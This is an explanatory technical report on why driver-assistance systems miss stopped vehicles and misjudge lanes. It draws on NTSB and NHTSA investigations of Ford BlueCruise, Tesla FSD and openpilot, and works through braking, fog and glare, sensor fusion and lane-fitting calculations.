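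The camera system detected no threat during those two seconds, and its checks for a blocked lens showed nothing unusual. The NTSB therefore thinks that the radar alone made the detection at 15 meters, and that a radar signal may not have been enough to trigger emergency braking. However, a camera image saved one second before impact, at only 120 by 160 pixels, shows the Elantra about 100 feet away and what looks like a person next to it. A human can make out the obstacle in this image, so darkness alone does not explain why the software missed it.

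The confidence level was also 0 for the Genesis, a real car that was leaving the lane, so it may measure confidence that an object is a threat rather than confidence that it exists. This would not change the outcome, since the Elantra was real and directly in the Ford's path.

By the time the system reported the Elantra, braking could have achieved very little. The distance a car needs to stop is:

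d = v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed and a the deceleration. At 72 mph (32.2 m/s) and 0.8 g (7.85 m/s²), the stopping distance is 66 meters. If the Ford had braked this hard at the start of the record, when the Elantra was 64 meters away, it would have hit the Elantra at about 13 mph. If it had started braking half a second later, the impact speed would have been about 38 mph. Full braking from 15 meters would have reduced the impact speed only to 63 mph, even if the brakes had reached full force instantly.

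Cruise control would not have slowed the Ford even with a confident detection, because it was traveling above the cut-off speed. Its speed rose from 70.7 to 72.3 mph in the last 1.2 seconds. Cruise control would be expected to speed up after a slower vehicle has left the lane, but the change is small, and the NTSB describes the speed as steady.

At the 45 mph speed limit, the cut-off would not have applied, and the Ford would have needed only 26 meters to stop. The NTSB concluded that at that speed, collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

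It is unclear how much the Genesis contributed by hiding the Elantra. The road's shape allowed a view of at least 524 feet, or about five seconds of travel at 71 mph. But the Genesis blocked the view for part of that time, and a two-second record is too short to show when it changed lanes.

In the San Antonio crash, eight days earlier, a Ford Mach-E traveling at 75 mph in hands-free mode hit a Honda CR-V that was stopped in the center lane of Interstate 10. The crash happened at 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, and killed the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds. A driver ahead of the Ford had changed lanes to avoid the Honda, by her estimate at least five seconds before the crash, and the NTSB found that the crash was not a cut-out.

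Emergency braking was on but never activated. In this crash, the BlueCruise module saved no data, possibly because it lost power, so no one can tell whether the sensors missed the Honda or the software disregarded it. The NTSB listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. The drivers in both crashes were distracted, and neither braked nor steered away.

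### What a lower threshold would cost

An obvious remedy is to let the system brake on weaker evidence. Some invented numbers show why this is difficult. Suppose that a car passes 100 objects per mile that could at first be mistaken for a stopped vehicle in its lane, such as signs, barrier ends, bridge supports and cars on the shoulder. Suppose also that the software brakes wrongly for one in a million of them:

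100 per mile × 1/1,000,000 = 1 needless braking per 10,000 miles

Now suppose a driver comes upon a stopped car in the lane at highway speed once every 50,000 miles. Even if the system detects every one of these cars, an error rate of one in a million means it will brake for nothing five times for every time it brakes for a real obstacle. If 129,222 cars, the number of Mach-Es in NHTSA's investigation, each travel 5,000 miles a year with the system on, together they will brake needlessly about 65,000 times a year.

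The next table compares four possible settings, again using invented numbers. They cover one million miles of driving, in which the car encounters 20 stopped vehicles.

| Setting | False alarms per million objects | Needless brakings | Stopped vehicles detected | Stopped vehicles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 10 | 1,000 | 98% | 0.4 |
| Middle | 1 | 100 | 90% | 2 |
| Strict | 0.1 | 10 | 60% | 8 |
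| Response switched off | 0 | 0 | 0% | 20 |

Switching from the middle to the strict setting prevents 90 needless brakings per million miles but makes the system miss six more stopped vehicles. The switch is worthwhile only if a missed vehicle does, on average, less than 15 times as much harm as a needless braking. A crash at 70 mph does far more harm than that, but the driver is supposed to notice a missed vehicle and brake, so not every miss causes a crash. If drivers catch 99 out of 100 missed vehicles, the six extra misses cause an average of 0.06 crashes, and the strict setting looks more reasonable.

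For cruise control, Ford's cut-off corresponds to the last row of the table. The cut-off is easiest to defend if drivers watch the road and know that the car won't slow down, but the complaints to NHTSA suggest that many did not know this.

Requiring the camera and radar to agree gives a lower false alarm rate than either sensor achieves alone. If each sensor wrongly reports one object in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same object once in a million times. But the system will also miss more real obstacles. If each sensor detects 95% of stopped cars, both will detect the same car about 90% of the time. If darkness reduces the camera's rate to 40%, the combined rate falls to 38%, and even a perfect radar could raise it only to 40%. The Philadelphia data fit this pattern, with a radar detection that the camera apparently never confirmed. Assuming independent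 errors is also optimistic, because a bridge can produce a radar echo and cast a shadow that confuses the camera at the same spot.

Designers can ease this trade-off by having the system respond in stages, starting with a warning or a slight reduction in speed while it collects more evidence. They can also limit the automation to speeds at which it can handle stopped cars. The NTSB recommended federal guidelines that would include maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do. Such limits would prevent a car from continuing to steer itself at speeds where its cruise control no longer responds to stopped vehicles, but they would also make the product less useful on fast highways, where many people want it most.

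### Phantom braking in Teslas

Tesla owners have reported the opposite error, cars braking for no reason. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation covering 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists about 25,900 incidents, excluding duplicates, or one for every 27 cars. Most came from Tesla's records, and 1,182 came from complaints to NHTSA.

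Drivers typically reported that the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in the lane. Many mentioned sunny weather and shadows on the road. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of 3.4 m/s², a little more than gentle braking. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to cancel the braking. The unexpected braking happened only with cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving switched on, and NHTSA treats it as separate from automatic emergency braking.

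Some of Tesla's data matched the timing of its switch from combined radar and camera sensing to cameras alone in mid-2021. Removing the radar may have increased false detections, because a shadow does not return a radar echo, but the evidence for this is limited. NHTSA had received 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by mid-February 2022. The complaints also coincided with a recall, news coverage and the opening of the investigation, all of which could have led more owners to complain.

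Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 that changed how the cars handled these situations. Complaints later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, though some owners may have got used to the problem or stopped reporting it. NHTSA does not publish a rate per mile, which would settle the question.

NHTSA closed the case on June 29, 2026, without requiring Tesla to do anything. It had found no collisions, and it judged that the braking did not reduce the distance to following vehicles enough to cause one. A calculation supports this for drivers who keep a normal distance. If the driver behind brakes in the same way 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by that delay times the drop in speed, 1.5 s × 6.7 m/s, or 10 meters. At 70 mph, a driver two seconds behind still has 53 of the original 63 meters, but one half a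 second behind has only about six meters left. As with its other closed cases, NHTSA said it had not ruled out a defect.

These 25,900 incidents caused no known collisions. The Ford investigation covered fewer than a fifth as many cars but found four crashes and three deaths. The comparison is rough because the two investigations collected different kinds of reports and there is no mileage data for either. Still, it suggests that carmakers could accept more mild, brief false braking to detect more stopped cars, provided drivers can easily override the braking.

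The same argument does not apply to hard braking. NHTSA is also investigating needless emergency braking in Daimler trucks from the 2017 to 2022 model years. It reviewed 347 reports that may be related, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death.

### Teslas that stopped in live lanes

Two fatal crashes in October 2025 may have involved a more dangerous kind of needless braking, but this is unconfirmed. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how the website Electrek matched the crashes to reports Tesla had filed with NHTSA. In both, a 2020 Model 3 was stopped in a freeway lane with a driver assistance system verified as engaged.

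The first Tesla stopped in the center lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida, at about 9:25 p.m. on October 6. A semitruck clipped it and pushed it into another semitruck, and the Tesla driver died. The second stopped on Loop 202 in Mesa, Arizona, shortly after 3 a.m. on October 31, and its driver died after a Ford F-350 pickup hit it from behind.

According to Popa, Tesla redacted the description of each crash, the software version and whether the car was within the system's intended operating area, calling them confidential business information. The public therefore does not know why the cars stopped. The cause could have been a false detection, a mechanical fault or something the driver did. The driver may also have fallen ill or asleep, since some systems stop the car when the driver does not respond to warnings. In that situation, Ford's system stops the car if it cannot detect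 the lane lines and otherwise slows it to about 6 mph.

NHTSA's phantom braking investigation offers little help in explaining these two deaths, because it covered only cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, and those cars slowed down but did not stop. Until the details are public, the deaths should not count as evidence of phantom braking. They show how dangerous it can be for a car to stop in a live lane, so stopping is not automatically a safe response when a system is unsure.

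### Emergency vehicles

Stopped vehicles were a problem for Tesla well before the BlueCruise crashes. NHTSA started investigating Autopilot in August 2021 because Teslas had hit emergency vehicles parked at the scene of earlier incidents. InsideEVs reported that the investigation later grew to cover 830,000 cars. According to a news report republished in techyes' *Tesla autopilot nhtsa crash investigation emergency vehicle*, most of these crashes happened after dark, but the scenes were marked with warning lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board.

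These scenes should be easier to recognize than an unlit car. Signs and bridges do not have flashing red and blue lights, so software can slow down for such lights without becoming more sensitive to other objects along the road. Tesla tried to improve Autopilot's detection of these scenes with a software update. In October 2021, NHTSA asked the company why it had not issued a recall for the update, according to Carrier Management (2021), an insurance trade publication. Detecting emergency lights would not help with an ordinary broken-down car, though, and the software still has to work out whether the vehicle with the lights is in the lane or beside it.

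The investigation lasted almost three years and ended after a recall of nearly every Tesla sold in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention. The news site Quartz reports that NHTSA had analyzed 956 crashes, at least 13 of which were fatal. Sources differ slightly on what another figure, 467 crashes, counts. Quartz describes these as cases in which Autopilot had not sufficiently required the driver's attention, while a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, describes them as all the crashes involving Autopilot that NHTSA had identified. Neither number shows how often Autopilot fails to detect stopped vehicles, because the investigation had expanded to other kinds of crashes by then.

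### The openpilot investigation

On September 21, 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of openpilot and the last three generations of comma.ai's devices after five crashes in which cars hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed a total of three people, and four of the five injured up to 11 others. Lambert reports that NHTSA had confirmed that the system was on in "multiple crashes". NHTSA's early assessment was that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles".

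One of the fatal crashes appears to have happened in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, in February 2026. A 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on while officers dealt with another crash. Two people in the Toyota's back seat died, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026). The RAV4 was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot that outside developers had modified.

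comma.ai had not responded to a request for comment when IT之家 reported on the investigation, and neither had its founder, George Hotz, who stepped back from daily operations in 2022. The company had, however, told NHTSA in its crash report that the device in Louisiana seemed to be running third-party software, Lambert found. NHTSA also says that some of the crashes may have involved modified versions. This could turn out to be important, since outside developers can change how the software brakes. But they can also leave the original detection model unchanged, so the name of the software alone does not show whether comma.ai's own version would have avoided the crash.

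According to IT之家, the company's website already lists vehicles stopped in the lane among the things that can affect openpilot's cruise control. It also says that openpilot deliberately limits how hard it can brake. Such a limit makes a false detection less dangerous but requires the system to detect a stopped car much earlier. If the limit were 3 m/s², for example, a car at 70 mph would need 163 meters to stop, compared with 62 meters at 0.8 g. The system would have to start braking when the stopped car is only about 14 pixels tall in the camera image.

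The investigation is at an early stage, and five crashes among roughly 30,000 devices can't be converted into a crash rate without data on how far people drove with them. The cases do suggest that the problem isn't limited to radar software that filters out stationary objects. openpilot's devices rely on cameras and a learned driving model, although some of the cars they control also have radar. Any such system needs a threshold for how much evidence of a stopped car triggers braking, and at highway speed it has to apply that threshold while the car is still far away.

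## Glare, fog and dust: when the camera cannot see and does not say so

A stopped car is hard to detect even in clear air. Low sun, fog, dust and dirt on the glass make it harder because they remove information from the image before any software processes it. People usually slow down when they can't see far ahead, but a driver assistance system does so only if its software checks how well the cameras are working. NHTSA suspects that this check in Tesla's Full Self-Driving fails in everyday conditions.

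### What happens to the image

Each pixel in a camera sensor saturates at a certain amount of light, recording the same maximum value however much more arrives. When the sun is low and straight ahead, the pixels around it saturate, so a white van and the sky behind it become one uniform patch. A shorter exposure prevents saturation, but it also darkens the shaded back of a truck until its details disappear in the sensor's noise.

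Sunlight also harms parts of the image that it does not saturate. Some of it scatters in the lens and the windshield, especially if the glass is dirty, and spreads over the picture like a veil. The contrast between an object and its background is:

C = (L_b − L_o)/L_b

L_b is the brightness of the background and L_o is the brightness of a darker object in front of it. If the background has a brightness of 100 and a truck has a brightness of 60, the contrast is 40%. A veil that adds 300 to both reduces the contrast to 40/400, or 10%.

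Fog has a similar effect that gets worse with distance. The droplets scatter the object's light away from the camera and scatter daylight toward it, so contrast falls exponentially:

C(d) = C₀ × e^(−3d/V)

C₀ is the contrast at close range, d the distance, and V the visibility, which meteorologists define as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. If the visibility is 150 meters, a car keeps 61% of its contrast at 25 meters, 22% at 75 meters and 5% at 150 meters. At 30 m/s, gentle braking has to begin 150 meters before a stopped sedan, where the sedan is 15 pixels tall and almost the same gray as everything around it. A detector that needs 20% of the close-range contrast would find the sedan at about 80 meters. Hard braking at 0.8 g takes 57 meters, which leaves 0.8 seconds before the braking must begin.

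Airborne dust follows the same formula, but visibility can drop within a few car lengths when wind lifts soil off a field. Dirt, ice and water drops on the glass block or blur part of the view, and even a small smudge can hide a distant car. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, condensation can also form inside Tesla's camera housings in cold or humid weather, and the software sometimes fails to detect it. Electrek does not say how often this happens.

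### Why a network can stay confident

A detector's confidence score does not always fall when the image gets worse, because it measures how closely the pixels resemble the training images, not how much information they contain.

In the earlier example, the raw scores were 4 for truck and 1 for background, which gave a 95% probability of a truck. In fog, the truck's edges and tail lights fade. Suppose the truck score drops to 1 and the background score rises to 3, because smooth gray patches in the training images were nearly always sky, road or wall. The same formula now gives an 88% probability of background. The network, which has no class for "too foggy to tell", is now wrong but almost as confident as before.

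End-to-end models have the same gap unless their training drives include enough thick fog, and drivers who slowed down in it.

In bad visibility, a driver assistance system has two separate tasks. It has to keep detecting the road and obstacles, which takes better cameras, more training images of fog and glare, or another kind of sensor. It also has to detect when its view is too poor to rely on, and then slow the car or alert the driver. Software for this second task is called degradation detection.

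A car that sees poorly can still be fairly safe if it correctly estimates how far it can see. In the fog described above, a car that detects obstacles at 80 meters and brakes gently (3 m/s²) after a one-second delay can stop in time from about 19 m/s (43 mph). Software that estimated its range correctly could slow the car to that speed and keep driving.

Software can detect some conditions much more easily than others. Mud stays in the same place in the image while the road moves past, and glare can be detected by counting saturated pixels. Fog is harder, since an empty road under an overcast sky also produces a smooth image with little contrast. The number of cars the detector has missed would be the most direct evidence of the problem, but the detector can't count cars it didn't detect.

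As with needless braking, false alerts limit how sensitive the check can be. If the software checks once a second and wrongly reports poor visibility once in 10,000 checks, the driver gets a false alert about every 2.8 hours, and many drivers will start ignoring the alerts.

### NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving

On October 17, 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of about 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving (FSD). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a car entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD on. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused a reported injury.

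NHTSA has since narrowed its definition of the alleged defect. Its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) described a failure "to fully detect or respond appropriately to" reduced visibility, which includes how the car drives in it. The current definition covers only a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. Earlier and clearer warnings might therefore fix the defect as NHTSA now defines it, even if the cameras see no better in fog.

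NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on March 18, 2026. By then it covered 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with one death and one injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. At 70 mph, a driver alerted one second before impact has 31 meters left, half the distance the car needs for a hard stop.

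Tesla's answers also revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. NHTSA found that in each of these, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In these cases, the cameras did not provide a usable view of the road, and the software did not recognize this early enough to help the driver.

Tesla introduced degradation detection when it began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021. It began developing an update on June 28, 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. That is a weak claim, since an earlier alert can affect a crash without preventing it. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and its concerns extend to the updated version.

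There is no mileage data to turn the nine crashes into a crash rate, and the true number may be higher. NHTSA is examining six more incidents and believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The agency can still investigate whether the warnings work, because the sequence of events in each crash is better evidence of that than the total.

NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall, Just Auto reported, citing Reuters. The analysis can end without a recall. Such analyses usually take up to 18 months, according to Electrek, so this one could run until September 2027.

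### The warnings in dispute

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further questions, many with long lists of subparts. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how much time passes between each of these events: an obstruction coming into view, the software recognizing it, the alert, and the handover to the driver. It also asks which conditions the software cannot recognize at all.

NHTSA asks Tesla about two versions of its degradation detection, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It wants the size of their training datasets, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, the thresholds, and the counts of correct and incorrect results. This suggests that both are trained classifiers. If so, they can miss an unfamiliar dust cloud for much the same reason that an object detector misses an unfamiliar trailer.

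The agency also wants to know what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false braking and slowing linked to poor visibility, and whether those changes had side effects. Tesla had good reason to work on the problem after the phantom braking complaints, but software that reacts to fewer shadows may also react later to real glare. Only comparing error counts from before and after each change would show whether it does.

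In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) calls this a softening of the warning. A driver looking out of the side window is unlikely to notice a silent yellow message, though the change could make sense if most of the alerts were false and drivers had begun to ignore them. NHTSA has asked for the studies behind the decision.

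The letter also quotes Tesla's public claims. The company wrote on X that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions" in reply to a video post saying that the system struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions were beyond what the system could handle. A driver who believed these posts would have had less reason to take over.

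### Direct photon counting

Tesla addresses glare with a technique it calls direct photon counting. According to NHTSA, the company said in an April 2025 earnings call that the technique eliminates the degradation in camera performance caused by glare.

Tesla keeps the technical details confidential, but judging by the name, the neural network seems to receive the sensor's raw light measurements rather than a processed picture. Ordinary processing might compress 4,096 levels of brightness into 256, merging every 16 neighboring levels into one. A faint outline that differs from its background by ten levels can then vanish, whereas the raw data would keep it. The camera could also use a shorter exposure to keep bright areas from washing out and still leave the network some detail in the dark ones.

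This could plausibly help a great deal with moderate glare, but "eliminates" is harder to believe. Raw data can't recover detail from a pixel that has reached its maximum, and it doesn't help with mud on the glass or light scattered by fog.

NHTSA asks which cars have photon counting, whether it would have improved detection in each crash, and whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds of its failsafe software because of it. The last question matters because if Tesla made the warnings less sensitive, expecting the cameras to cope with glare, and they cope less well than it expected, drivers would lose both the detection and the alert.

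### "Radar Saves Us"

In one question, NHTSA asks Tesla for the emails, meeting notes and test records behind an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the company had submitted earlier in the investigation. The agency says the document appears relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone.

Electrek writes that the document "almost certainly" contains Tesla's own analysis showing that radar detects situations cameras miss. That may be right, but Electrek is guessing from the title. The document could also be a proposal that Tesla tested and rejected, or a collection of incidents from the years when its cars had radar.

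Tesla was due to answer NHTSA's information request by August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to September 23 for eight questions, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and false braking. The answer about the yellow alert was still due on August 12. By early December 2026, there was still no public response, recall or closure of the investigation.

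There may well be answers that the public cannot read. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep marked parts of its first response secret "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could profit from them and that others could use them to smear the brand. In July 2025 it made a similar request for a presentation on photon counting that contained data from low-visibility situations (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025). NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that no public version of another response from that summer is available. Some of this secrecy is normal for product development, but it prevents outsiders from checking the claim that photon counting solves the glare problem.

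### Cameras alone or several sensors

Some of Tesla's engineers reportedly advised against dropping the radar. Musk defended the decision in messages to Electrek's editor. "Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise," he wrote, and he expected cameras alone to be safer than cameras with radar. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time. Electrek reports that the editor pointed him to existing high-resolution radars and that Musk did not reply to that part.

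Musk called radar plus vision safer only in reference to a radar he believed to be unavailable. He said the opposite about ordinary car radar, so Electrek goes too far in summing this up as a private admission that the combination is safer.

Can a second sensor really make a system worse? It can, depending on how the software combines the two. Suppose a camera estimates a car's sideways position with a typical error of 0.5 meters and a radar with an error of 1.5 meters, and the errors are independent. A plain average has an error of:

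√(0.5² + 1.5²)/2 = 0.79 meters

This is worse than the camera alone, which is consistent with Musk's argument. But software can give the more precise sensor more weight. The best weights are proportional to 1/error², here 90% for the camera and 10% for the radar, and they reduce the error to 0.47 meters. With correct weights, an additional independent sensor never increases the expected error.

The correct weights for combining camera and radar readings change with the weather. If fog raises the camera's error to 5 meters and the software keeps the clear-weather weights, the combined error is 4.5 meters, compared with 1.4 meters if the weights are updated. So a car with radar still needs software that detects when its camera is degraded. The radar makes this easier, because if it still detects a vehicle that the camera has lost, that is a sign that something is wrong with the camera.

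The main argument for using several sensors is that they fail under different conditions. Car radar uses waves about four millimeters long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog almost undisturbed. Lidar uses light with a wavelength shorter than the droplets' width, so fog scatters it much as it scatters daylight.

| Condition | Camera | Radar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
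| Low sun ahead | saturated pixels, low contrast | unaffected | mostly unaffected |
| Fog | contrast falls with distance | nearly unaffected | shorter range |
| Airborne dust | like fog, often sudden | nearly unaffected | shorter range, false echoes |
| Dirt on the sensor | blocked or blurred areas | weaker signal under thick slush | blocked areas |
| Stopped car near a bridge or sign | clear if the image is good | hard to separate | clear shape at sufficient range |

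Radar therefore seems the natural backup in fog and glare, but how much it would have helped in the nine crashes depends on whether the vehicles that FSD lost track of were moving, which NHTSA has not published. Even the simple radar Tesla removed would probably have tracked moving vehicles, since that is what car radar does best, but it might have discarded stationary ones along with the signs and bridges. The pedestrian would also have been difficult to detect, because a human body returns a much weaker radar echo than a car.

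Having radar is not enough either. If the software requires both sensors to agree, as Ford's emergency braking did in the Philadelphia night crash, a poor camera image can cancel radar's advantage.

Tesla also argues that enough data makes up for the missing sensors. The company wrote on X that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter". That is about 200 million miles a day, which must include many miles in fog. Training on them can teach a network to recognize a car from a fainter outline and to drive more slowly when outlines are faint. But when fog is dense enough that the outline isn't in the image, more data can't help the network detect the car and can only help it recognize that the camera can't see.

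Measurements are needed to show how far away that point is. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the maximum distances at which its system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and for tests in poor visibility from before and after the company dropped radar. Those figures would be better evidence in the dispute than Musk's messages or the title of an internal document. A fair comparison should also include current high-resolution radar, because the radar Tesla removed is now easy for both sides to criticize.

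### Flashing emergency lights

Light can also disrupt detection without blinding the camera. After learning of the Tesla crashes with parked emergency vehicles, researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and Fujitsu found that a detector's confidence score for a car rises and falls with the flashing of the car's emergency lights. They call the effect PaniCar, or EpileptiCar in another version of the work.

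Flashing emergency lights change the vehicle's colors in the camera image, so in some frames it looks less like the cars in the training data, according to Feldman, Shams and colleagues. The team tested driver assistance functions built into dashcams bought online, and the effect was especially clear in the dark, according to Government Technology's *Can emergency vehicle lights confuse automated driving systems?*. They also recorded the confidence scores of standard object detectors for each frame. *PaniCar* (2025) reports that under red and blue lights, 20% of the scores for the car fell below 0.4.

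When a detector misses a vehicle in one frame in five, the pattern of the misses matters as much as their number. Suppose a camera takes 30 frames a second, the lights repeat their pattern twice a second, and a tracker needs ten detections in a row to report a vehicle. Each cycle then has 15 frames, three of them bad. If the three bad frames are consecutive, the 12 good ones are too, which is enough for the tracker. If every fifth frame is bad, the tracker never gets more than four good frames in a row and never reports the vehicle. This fits the researchers' finding that the frequency of the flashing determines how a detector's confidence behaves over time. A lower confidence threshold would keep more of the weak frames but would usually also produce more false detections.

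Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, tried four software methods for removing lens flare from images and found them too slow and not effective enough for driving. Their own remedy, Caracetamol, uses training aimed specifically at vehicles with flashing lights. On two detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, it raised the average confidence by 0.20 and the lower bound by 0.33. The lower bound is the more useful figure because detections are missed when confidence dips. A score that used to drop to 0.3 would now drop only to about 0.63, above a threshold of 0.5. Caracetamol processes 30 to 50 frames a second, fast enough for a typical driving camera.

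Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who was not involved, called the research "sound", according to Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System*. The main limitation is that both detectors are years old, and a dashcam that warns the driver is much simpler than a system that combines several cameras and controls the brakes. The tests make flashing lights a plausible but unproven factor in Tesla's crashes with emergency vehicles. Teslas could have hit police cars parked in traffic lanes simply because those cars were stationary.

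## How lane-keeping goes wrong without an attacker

When a driver assistance system misses an obstacle, the car usually continues as before. Lane centering steers all the time, so when it misjudges where the lane is, it steers the car out of the lane. Worn paint at an exit can be enough to cause this, even on a clear day on an ordinary highway.

### From painted lines to a steering command

In a conventional system, a neural network marks the points in the camera image where it finds lane lines and gives each line a confidence score. The software projects these points onto the road surface, usually assuming that the road is flat, and fits a smooth curve through them. A low-order polynomial is a common choice:

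y(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + c₃x³

Here x is the distance ahead of the car and y is the sideways position of the line, both in meters, with left as positive. c₀ is the line's sideways position at the car, c₁ is the angle between the line and the car's direction (in radians, for small angles), c₂ is half the line's curvature, and c₃ is one sixth of the rate at which the curvature changes along the road. Averaging the curves for the left and right lines gives the center of the lane. If the left line is 1.6 meters away and the right line is 2.0 meters away, the car is 0.2 meters left of center.

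A controller then calculates how to steer. A simple steering law is:

κ = κ_road − k_e × e − k_θ × θ

κ is the curvature of the path the car should drive, or one divided by its radius, and κ_road is the curvature of the lane. The lateral error e is how far the car is to the left of the center, and the heading error θ is the angle by which it points to the left of the lane's direction. The constants k_e and k_θ set how strongly the car responds. With k_e = 0.001 and k_θ = 0.06, a car half a meter too far left on a straight road steers right along a curve with a radius of 2,000 meters, which passengers barely feel. The θ term straightens the car as it nears the center. Without it, the car would swing past the center and weave.

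The software calculates both errors from the fitted curve and has no other measure of where the lane is. If the curve shifts a meter to the left, the controller steers left until the car is in the middle of the wrong path and both errors are zero.

The far end of the fitted lane curve is the least reliable part. For a camera with a focal length of 1,500 pixels, mounted 1.3 meters above the road, the stretch from 50 to 100 meters ahead fills only about 20 rows of the image. Suppose the software fits a quadratic curve to points up to 40 meters away, and the last point is 0.2 meters off. If the curve has the right position and direction at the car, it will be 0.8 meters off at 80 meters.

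openpilot's end-to-end model, which does not steer by fitted lines, can keep going where there is no paint, but it still has to judge from the image where the lane goes.

### How a small heading error grows

A car that points slightly to one side of its lane moves sideways by:

sideways distance = v × t × sin θ

At 30 m/s, a heading error of 2 degrees moves the car 1.05 meters sideways in one second (30 × sin 2°). A car 1.9 meters wide has about 0.9 meters of space on each side in a typical 3.7-meter lane, so it reaches the line in just under a second. After two seconds, more than half of the car is in the next lane.

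If the steering itself is wrong, the heading error keeps growing, and the sideways distance increases with the square of time (½κv²t², where κ is the error in curvature, v the speed and t the time). At 30 m/s on a straight road, a car steering along a curve with a radius of 1,000 meters moves 0.45 meters sideways in the first second, 1.8 meters in two seconds and 4 meters in three.

A gust of wind can also turn a car by a degree or two, but the controller corrects this within a few frames if its lane estimate is correct. The danger arises when the estimate is wrong or the system switches off in the middle of a curve.

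### What misleads the lane detector

Worn paint is the simplest problem. A line that has lost most of its contrast gets a lower confidence score, and the software may follow something more visible nearby instead. On pale concrete, that can be a strip of dark sealant between two slabs or the shadow of a guardrail. Both are long, thin and parallel to the road, like a lane line. People can exploit the same weakness by deliberately marking the road.

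Doubled lines are common in work zones, where crews grind off the old paint and put down temporary lines. The grinding leaves scars that can be as visible as the new paint, especially on a wet road. If the software picks a line half a meter from the correct one, the calculated lane center shifts by a quarter of a meter. If it alternates between the two lines, the car weaves. Smoothing over many frames reduces the weaving but slows the response to real changes in the lane.

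At an exit, one lane line curves away from the other. Software that follows both lines measures a widening lane, and by the time the lane is twice its normal width, its center has moved 1.85 meters toward the exit. The software therefore has to identify which line still belongs to the lane. The smoothness of the fitted curve doesn't help, because a line that leads to the exit can be just as smooth as one that stays with the lane.

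Where a lane line is missing altogether, the software has to estimate its position. It can assume a standard lane width and measure from the remaining line, follow the vehicle ahead, or extend the last good curve. Each method works most of the time, but the vehicle ahead may be changing lanes, and the road may bend. If the road has started to curve with a radius of 500 meters, a car that follows a straight extension of the lane for one second at 30 m/s ends up 0.9 meters off center. Neural networks can also fill gaps. People who label training images often draw lane lines straight through gaps and behind other vehicles, so the network learns to output a complete line where only part of one is visible. The inferred part may then have nearly the same confidence score as real paint.

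### Tests of production cars

Wang, Wang and colleagues examined how often these causes appear when factory systems fail on real roads (*Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, 2025). They used OpenLKA, a collection of driving video matched with data from the cars' internal networks. It contains 389.1 hours from 62 production models (*OpenLKA*, 2025).

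In clear conditions on nearly straight roads, the cars stayed within 0.2 meters of the center of the lane. Wang and colleagues counted a deviation of more than 0.25 meters as an anomaly. They counted a deviation of more than 0.65 meters, or the system switching off, as a critical failure. Faded lines, low contrast between lines and pavement, and sharp curves were the most common conditions in the failures, often in combination. In one case, on a pale road with white lines, the car drifted 0.4 meters to the right and then 0.8 meters to the left while a large truck was passing on the left, and the driver had to take over.

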